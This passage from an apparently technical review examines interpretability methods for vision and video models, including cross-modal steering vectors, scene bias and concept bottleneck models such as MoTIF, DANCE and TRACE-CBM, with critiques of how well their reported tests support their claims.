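Even a close match between a supervised "white tail" feature and an autoencoder feature wouldn't show that they detect white tails. The usual bird labels follow the species, so both features could be detecting the same few species. Rocchi and colleagues say the supervised concepts are a partial reference and reflect human choices and biases. But a concept that emerges without labels is at least not an artefact of them.

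### From text to pictures and back

Labelling pictures with CLIP assumes that a phrase and the visible concept correspond inside the model. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to vision-language models and found that nearly all the activity was in features that respond almost only to text or almost only to images. Text and image features are still meaningfully linked, because they are active on matching inputs and point in similar directions. However, matching activity is weak evidence of shared meaning, since features for different concepts, such as throwing and baseball, are also often active together.

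Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, ran a better-controlled test on three models that each use the same weights to generate text and images. For each of eight concepts, they wrote 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". They subtracted one sentence's hidden representation from the other's and averaged the differences. Both sentences have the same subject, so most of the subject's contribution cancels out. For images, they had an editing model make happier and sadder versions of the same picture while keeping the subject, pose, framing and background. They inspected every pair by hand and replaced the few failures.

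They then added the text vector to the model's hidden representations while it generated images, and the image vector while it generated text. A language model compared each output with an unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. *Recovery* is the transferred vector's success divided by that of a vector from the same medium as the output.

In the model UniAR, text vectors recovered 84% of the effect on images at the middle layers, and image vectors recovered 74% of the effect on text. In the other two models, Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors recovered 110% and 120% of the effect on images. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these figures are so high mostly because those models' own image vectors were weak. Emotion transferred almost equally well in both directions (95% on average). Size transferred well from text to images (112%) but poorly from images to text (32%).

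This is fairly strong evidence that some concepts have a direction that works in both media, because differences in topic can't easily explain vectors made from such closely matched pairs. The scoring is less strict, since the judge only had to decide which output was happier. A vector that turned a street scene into a birthday party would have succeeded. Some effects look like associations. For example, a vector for formal language produced more formal clothes and rooms, which could reflect either a general concept of formality or the places where people tend to speak formally.

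The study also found that the text and image vectors for many concepts point in similar directions. The image vector is the average change in an image's representation when someone edits only the concept. If the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees, these edits raise the image's score along the text vector on average, even though the rest of the scene stays the same. Zeng and colleagues found that the closer the two vectors were, the better they transferred.

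The clearest failure was left and right, whose vectors had almost no effect on the other medium and worked moderately at best within one medium. This may be partly because the method averages an image's representation over all positions, which removes much of the information about where things are. But left and right also have no typical subject matter, so a model can't draw on what usually accompanies them, as it can with the other concepts, such as smiles with happiness or mud with dirt.

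## Video models

Actions are a demanding test for concept features because recognizing them can require information from more than one frame, such as whether a ball leaves a person's hand. But the setting is visible in nearly every frame, so a network can often guess the action from a single one. Captions can also suggest an action that the clip doesn't show. For example, a caption about a pitcher makes "throwing" a plausible label even if the clip ends before the pitch.

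*Scene bias* is a video model's tendency to recognise an action by its setting instead of its movement. One way to measure it is to change the background. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a concept model called DANCE, which correctly named 87.5% of the actions in UCF-101, a standard set of short clips of 101 actions. On UCF-101-SCUBA, a version with altered backgrounds, the paper reports two accuracies before any correction, 84.0% and 77.7%, perhaps for different sets of backgrounds. The people in the clips still perform the same actions, so the drop of 3.5 to 9.8 points suggests how much the model had relied on the surroundings, though part of it may come from the unnatural look of edited footage.

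### Tests that separate an action from its scene

Other edits also affect movement and setting differently. The table shows how two features named "throwing" should respond to edits to a clip of a pitcher throwing in a stadium.

| Change | Feature that detects throwing | Feature that detects baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the frames | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Repeat one frame throughout | Weaker | Unchanged |
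| Replace the stadium with a street | Unchanged | Weaker |
| Hide the pitcher | Inactive | Mostly unchanged |
| Show a snowball fight instead | Active | Inactive |

Each of these tests leaves some cues in place. A frozen picture of a raised arm still suggests a throw, so a feature that still activates on a frozen frame may be responding to posture and not to the stadium. Replacing the stadium leaves the pitcher's uniform and glove, which also indicate baseball. Shuffling the frames makes people jump around in ways they don't in real video, so accuracy could drop partly because the input is strange. Playing a clip backwards avoids most of that problem, because every frame stays the same and only the direction of movement changes.

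### Concepts from people's explanations

*Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDEx, an early method that took its concepts from crowdworkers' written explanations of how they labeled short video clips. One dataset had 2,000 baseball clips, with strike, ball, foul, out and in play as the possible labels. The other had 2,020 everyday clips in ten categories, such as cooking, music and animals.

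A parser cut the explanations into phrases such as "the batter hit the ball", and a clustering method grouped phrases with similar meanings. It measured the distance between two phrases as

d = d_text + λ·d_label

where d_text compares their wording, d_label compares the video labels they occur with, and λ weights the second part. Without d_label, phrases about a ball passing inside and outside the strike zone would end up in the same group. The researchers then picked a small set of concepts that kept 90% of the phrases' information about the video label. This reduced 1,885 baseball phrases to 78 concepts.

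The network analysed each frame, combined the frames over time, predicted the concepts and then predicted the label from those concepts. Both parts were trained jointly. The network classified 68.4% of the baseball clips correctly, the same as an ordinary network, and predicted the concepts with an AUC of 0.88. On the everyday clips, both networks classified 61.7% correctly, and the concept AUC was 0.86.

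Every clip in the baseball dataset shows baseball, which controls for topic. A feature that detected only the sport would have an AUC of 0.5, so these features must have picked up something more specific. The everyday categories don't provide this control because most of them are topics.

In the baseball data, however, the label can act as the topic. Workers wrote their explanations to justify a label they had chosen, and a concept counts as present only if its phrase appears in the explanation. A worker who calls a pitch a foul may mention that the batter hit the ball, while another worker describing a ball in play may mention only the catch. A feature could then predict "the batter hit the ball" partly by detecting fouls. This is more likely because the method favours phrases that predict the label.

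A classifier given only the concept labels reached 75.7% on baseball and 65.2% on the everyday clips. Jeyakumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are meaningful and that better concept detection could improve the model. But the explanations may also contain clues to the label that the video does not. In a user study, participants preferred the model's concepts to three alternatives, including single words and random concepts, in 68% of responses for baseball and 57% for the everyday clips. The paper reports no tests with altered frame order, backgrounds or people.

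### Following text concepts through time

MoTIF, which Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, developed, keeps track of when each concept occurs. It processes a video in four steps:

1. It splits the video into windows, usually of 8 to 32 frames.
2. A pretrained vision-language model scores how well each window matches each phrase in a list of concepts.
3. For each concept separately, an attention mechanism updates the score in one window using that concept's scores in the others.
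4. A linear classifier computes a score for every action in each window, and the model combines these scores over time.

The last step uses the formula

ℓ = τ·log Σₜ exp(ℓₜ/τ)

where ℓₜ is an action's score in window t and τ controls how strongly the largest score dominates. With τ = 1, scores of 5, 1 and 1 give about 5.04, so one convincing window is enough. This sum is the same in any order, and the order of windows can affect the answer only through the attention step.

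MoTIF has no concept loss. Its concept features are a vision-language model's scores, apart from later adjustments, so that model's errors enter the bottleneck directly. With some vision-language models, Knab and colleagues scored a single random frame from each window, so even the score for "throw" came from a still image. The main versions used the Perception Encoder, which combines several frames. A separate model, Qwen3 30B, generated the list of concepts from training clips and their action labels.

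#### Shuffled windows

To test whether MoTIF uses order, Knab's team shuffled the windows of the test videos. They also built an artificial dataset whose five classes differ only in how some numbers change over time, for example by rising or falling.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | 87.0% | 21.1% |
| Breakfast (cooking) | 87.3% | 85.2–86.6% |
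| HMDB51 (varied actions) | 79.9% | 77.1–78.5% |
| UCF-101 | 94.7% | 94.5–94.6% |
| Something-Something V2 | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |

On the artificial data, shuffling reduced accuracy almost to the 20% expected from guessing, so the design can use order when nothing else helps, but it rarely needs to on real videos. Among the real videos, accuracy dropped most on Something-Something V2, whose class names, such as "putting something onto something", give little information about the objects or the place.

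However, the shuffling test leaves the frames inside each window in order. A window may contain most of a quick movement, so MoTIF could still use motion on UCF-101 without being affected by the test. Freezing each window to a single frame would help show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report that test, or any with swapped backgrounds or hidden people.

The gap between MoTIF and ordinary video models suggests the same weakness. On UCF-101, MoTIF's best version scored 98.4%, compared with 99.6% for VideoMAE V2, a strong model without concepts. On Something-Something V2, the scores were 41.9% and 76.8%. Some of the difference comes from keeping the vision-language model fixed, since adapting it to this dataset raised one version of MoTIF from 37.3% to 44.8%. Letting the concepts interact freely, instead of keeping them separate, also raised accuracy on this dataset by up to 10 points,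 but made it harder to attribute an answer to individual concepts.

#### Objects and actions

The researchers also compared lists containing only objects, only actions, or both. These are the results with one version of the Perception Encoder:

| Concepts | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF-101 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.6% | 80.0% | 96.8% | 33.8% |
| Actions | 85.1% | 81.3% | 97.0% | 36.4% |
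| Both | 83.2% | 81.8% | 97.0% | 37.3% |

Object concepts alone are nearly sufficient on UCF-101. Knab's team interpret the larger advantage of actions on Something-Something V2 as evidence that action concepts capture information beyond static objects. That may be true, but accuracy is as poor a test of what the phrases mean here as it is for image models. A further experiment with lists of words and phrases is also hard to interpret, since the lists differed in length:

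| List for Something-Something V2 | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 60 | 18.0% |
| Phrases such as "lift the box" | 104 | 22.1% |
| Verbs | 135 | 24.4% |
| Original list | 284 | 30.0% |
| All concepts | 391 | 29.8% |

Accuracy rises with the number of concepts until it levels off, so the verbs may have outperformed the nouns only because there were more than twice as many of them. A fairer comparison would use lists of equal length, or random verbs from an unrelated field.

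Some concepts also nearly name the class being predicted. With one vision-language model, the top concept in 90% of explanations for HMDB51 closely resembled the name of some action class, and in 59% it resembled the predicted class. Explaining a prediction of throwing by the concept "throw" adds little. After the researchers removed such concepts and retrained, MoTIF still beat a time-averaging version on three of the four datasets, so its advantage doesn't depend on them.

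#### Removing concepts

Setting the most influential concept to zero throughout a video changed 50% of MoTIF's predictions on Breakfast and 40% on HMDB51. Removing a random concept changed about 3%. The concepts therefore affect the output, but some of the influential ones describe the setting. In one clip of a person applying lipstick, MoTIF predicted shaving because "barber chair" was active, and removing that concept corrected the answer. In another, a film character eats an apple and then throws it away. The correct label was "throw", but the visible apple activated "eat", and MoTIF predicted that instead.

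### Motion without words

Lee and colleagues argue that text is poorly suited to describing motion. People immediately recognise the twist of a torso in a baseball swing but find it hard to put into words. DANCE therefore represents motion as sequences of body poses and uses words only for objects and scenes.

To label motions, the researchers selected short segments around frames where the picture changed, estimated the positions of the person's joints in every frame, and clustered similar sequences. Each cluster is a motion concept, and a video gets that label if any of its selected segments falls in the cluster. For the other concepts, GPT-4o listed objects and places that usually accompany each action, and a video-text model scored how well they matched each clip.

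The object and scene labels therefore describe context by design, but the motion labels contain no information about clothing, equipment or background. A pitcher and a person throwing a snowball could get the same motion label if they move similarly. Their language-based labels would match only if the labelling model recognised the movement in both settings.

Pose labels can't distinguish a real throw from a pretend one if the arm moves the same way. The joint positions are also two-dimensional, so the same throw may look different from another angle, and sports broadcasts tend to use standard camera positions. Clusters have no names, so the user has to interpret each cluster's typical pose sequence.

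#### Accuracy and user ratings

DANCE feeds the output of a fixed, pretrained video network into a linear layer with separate groups of motion, object and scene features. A linear classifier then predicts the action. Lee and colleagues compared it with two label-free bottlenecks that used GPT-4o's verbal descriptions of motion. One of these used the same objects and scenes as DANCE.

| Model | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF-101 |
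|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| Motion in words, two versions | 87.4–89.9% | 96.3–97.7% | 65.3–66.5% | 83.7–85.5% |
| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |

DANCE did better than both verbal versions on all four datasets. This suggests that pose labels preserve useful information, but it doesn't show that each feature detects its own pose sequence.

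A user study tested that match more directly. Participants saw a randomly chosen motion concept with six clips in which it was the most active, and rated how well it matched the movement on a scale from 1 to 5. Pose concepts averaged 4.3, concepts written by experts 3.4 and GPT-4o's concepts 2.3. GPT-4o's low score suggests that people often didn't see the named motion in the clips that activated the feature most strongly. The high score for poses doesn't rule out that the features track topics instead of movements. If a pitching pose is shown with six clips of baseball pitches, participants would rate the match highly even if the feature detects the stadium rather than the arm.

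In a second study, participants preferred DANCE's explanations to those of each of three other methods in more than 70% of responses. The study measured how helpful the explanations seemed, and people may prefer a clear explanation even when it is wrong.

#### Are the motion features free of the scene?

The three groups of features have separate weights, but they are all computed from the same representation of the whole video. A motion feature can therefore use the stadium as evidence for a pitching pose. Pose labels correct the labelling errors that would reward a baseball detector, but they don't remove the real correlation between pitching and stadiums.

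Two tests give some evidence that the features respond to motion. In one, Lee and colleagues reversed a clip of a person bowing, and DANCE changed its prediction to "burpee", relying on a motion that looked like standing up. The scene and the objects were identical in both directions, so they can't explain the change. This is a single example, and measuring how often predictions change across many reversed clips would give much stronger evidence.

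The second test used clips with altered backgrounds. For volleyball spikes, a relevant motion feature was still active on these clips, but the final classifier gave it a weight of zero. Changing this weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and caused one new error. The feature was evidently useful outside its normal setting, and the scene bias lay at least partly in the classifier. The classifier probably dropped the feature because training penalises non-zero weights and the court and net already identified the action. Similar changes for golf and tennis swings raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.0%.

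The main experiments don't test clips with shuffled or frozen frames, or clips with the people hidden. They also lack the usual controls for probes, which apply because DANCE trains linear readouts on a fixed network. The most useful control would be to shuffle the pose labels among clips of the same action, to check that the features detect more than the action.

### Recipes and the level of detail

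Cooking videos last for minutes and consist of many steps, so the order of concepts could matter more than in a short clip. In *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026) tested how detailed the concepts need to be. They made three lists of concepts from people's descriptions of the steps in YouCook2, a set of cooking videos covering 89 recipes. One list kept the full descriptions, one reduced them to verb phrases such as "add salt to pot", and one split them into objects and simple actions. They also ran the experiment on videos of 44 household activities.

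The model divides a video into overlapping six-second segments and scores each segment against thousands of concepts with the Perception Encoder. It keeps only the highest scores and passes them to a transformer, which can combine different concepts across time. Accuracy on the recipes was 88.8% with 20 full descriptions per segment, 89.3% with 20 verb phrases, and 89.5% with 20 objects and 20 actions. A model that used the video representation directly reached 90.7%.

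Yoshiyama and colleagues conclude that coarse concepts may be enough for this task. The size of the concept lists could also explain their results. Each list has more than 8,000 concepts, so the particular 20 or 40 active in a segment could identify a dish even if their names were wrong. A list of 1,895 general cooking concepts, which a language model wrote without seeing the dataset, still gave 86.6%. Random phrases would be a useful further control.

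Keeping every score instead of the top 20 lowered accuracy on the recipes to between 72% and 75%. That many scores almost certainly preserve the whole video representation, so the drop probably came from training on so many irrelevant inputs rather than from losing information.

To measure how much the timing of concepts mattered, the researchers replaced the transformer with a small network that received each concept's average score over the video. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 86.0%, though the change of network may explain part of the drop. Most recipes are recognisable from their ingredients and utensils alone. The paper reports no tests with shuffled segments or changed backgrounds.

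Yoshiyama and colleagues set one concept to zero throughout the video and measure the drop in the probability of the correct recipe. For a video of miso soup, the most important concept was "dissolve some miso and add it to the soup", but removing it lowered the probability by only about 0.007. For spaghetti and meatballs, the largest drop was about 0.06. An explanation that lists the top five concepts can therefore look convincing even though the answer barely depends on any one of them. The researchers suggest that miso soup involves several equally important steps, and warn that removing concepts one at a time misses their combined effects.

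### Forecasting what happens next

TRACE-CBM (unrelated to the TraCE method mentioned earlier) predicts upcoming activities in video. In *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give it five windows of 32 frames and have it forecast the next three. They test it on BARISTA, a set of coffee-making videos, and on two cooking datasets, Breakfast and MPII Cooking 2.

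The model starts with similarity scores for 128 concepts and converts each to a value between 0 and 1. It then updates the values step by step:

new value = σ(log(r/(1 − r)) + λm)

Here r is a concept's current value, m is a weighted sum of related concepts' values in the same and the previous window, λ is a learned weight, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If r is 0.5 and λm is 1, the new value is about 0.73. Predicted activities also feed back into the concepts. A linear classifier predicts the activity from the concepts at every step, and training pushes the forecast concepts towards the later windows' actual scores.

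TRACE-CBM correctly predicted the activity three windows ahead 67.4% of the time on BARISTA, 42.9% on Breakfast and 38.7% on MPII. A version that copied the last observed concept values into the future scored 66.0%, 42.9% and 38.2%. Forecasting how the concepts would change therefore added very little accuracy. Activities often continue from one window to the next, so a model can predict many future activities by recognising the current one. When the activity changed, TRACE-CBM was right only 16% to 21% of the time.

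#### What the edits showed

A user can edit a concept's value or the model's estimate of the current activity, and the change carries forward through the forecast. The table shows the share of wrong forecasts that each type of edit corrected.

| Information used to choose the edits | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed concepts only, five edits | 2.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| True current activity, one edit | 3.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
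| True current and next two activities, three edits | 8.0% | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| True future activity and concept scores, five edits | 20.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

Concept edits worked reasonably well only when they used information from the future, which a real user would not have. Knab and colleagues describe these results as upper bounds and say that choosing good edits without it remains an open problem. A language model that saw the current frames, but not the future, corrected 10% to 13% of wrong forecasts, but on average its edits made the correct activity less likely.

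The researchers also tried to steer the forecast towards a requested activity. On Breakfast, a simple rule that edited only the model's beliefs about which activity was under way made the requested activity the top prediction in 90% of cases. When the rule edited only the concepts, it succeeded in 10% of cases, close to the 7% for random concept edits. Most of the control therefore came from editing the activity beliefs rather than the named concepts.

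#### Whether the scores match the frames

The concept names mattered little for forecasting accuracy, which changed by at most 1.3 points when Knab's team replaced each dataset's concepts with one general list of 128. With the general list, edits that used future information corrected a smaller share of errors on BARISTA but a larger share on the other two datasets.

They also checked whether the concepts were visible, which few studies of video models do. They used Gemma-3-27B, a vision-language model that had no part in writing the concepts, to judge whether the concepts appeared in the frames of 300 windows. Measured against these judgements, the observed concept scores had an AUROC of 0.53 on BARISTA, 0.64 on Breakfast and 0.58 on MPII, where 0.5 is chance. The forecast scores did about as well, so forecasting added little error to scores that were already unreliable.

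Errors in Gemma's labels may explain part of the weak agreement. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 240 cases by hand, and the observed scores agreed better with those labels, with an AUROC of 0.75. Gemma's agreement with the researcher was 0.69. This is limited evidence because only one person labelled the sample, but even the higher figure leaves many errors. In one BARISTA video, turning down "coffee grinder" changed the forecast from adding coffee to no labelled activity, so the forecast depends on that feature. It is much less certain that the feature represents a coffee grinder, because agreement on BARISTA is so weak. Hiding the grinder in the video would test this directly, but the paper reports no tests with hidden objects, swapped backgrounds or shuffled frames.
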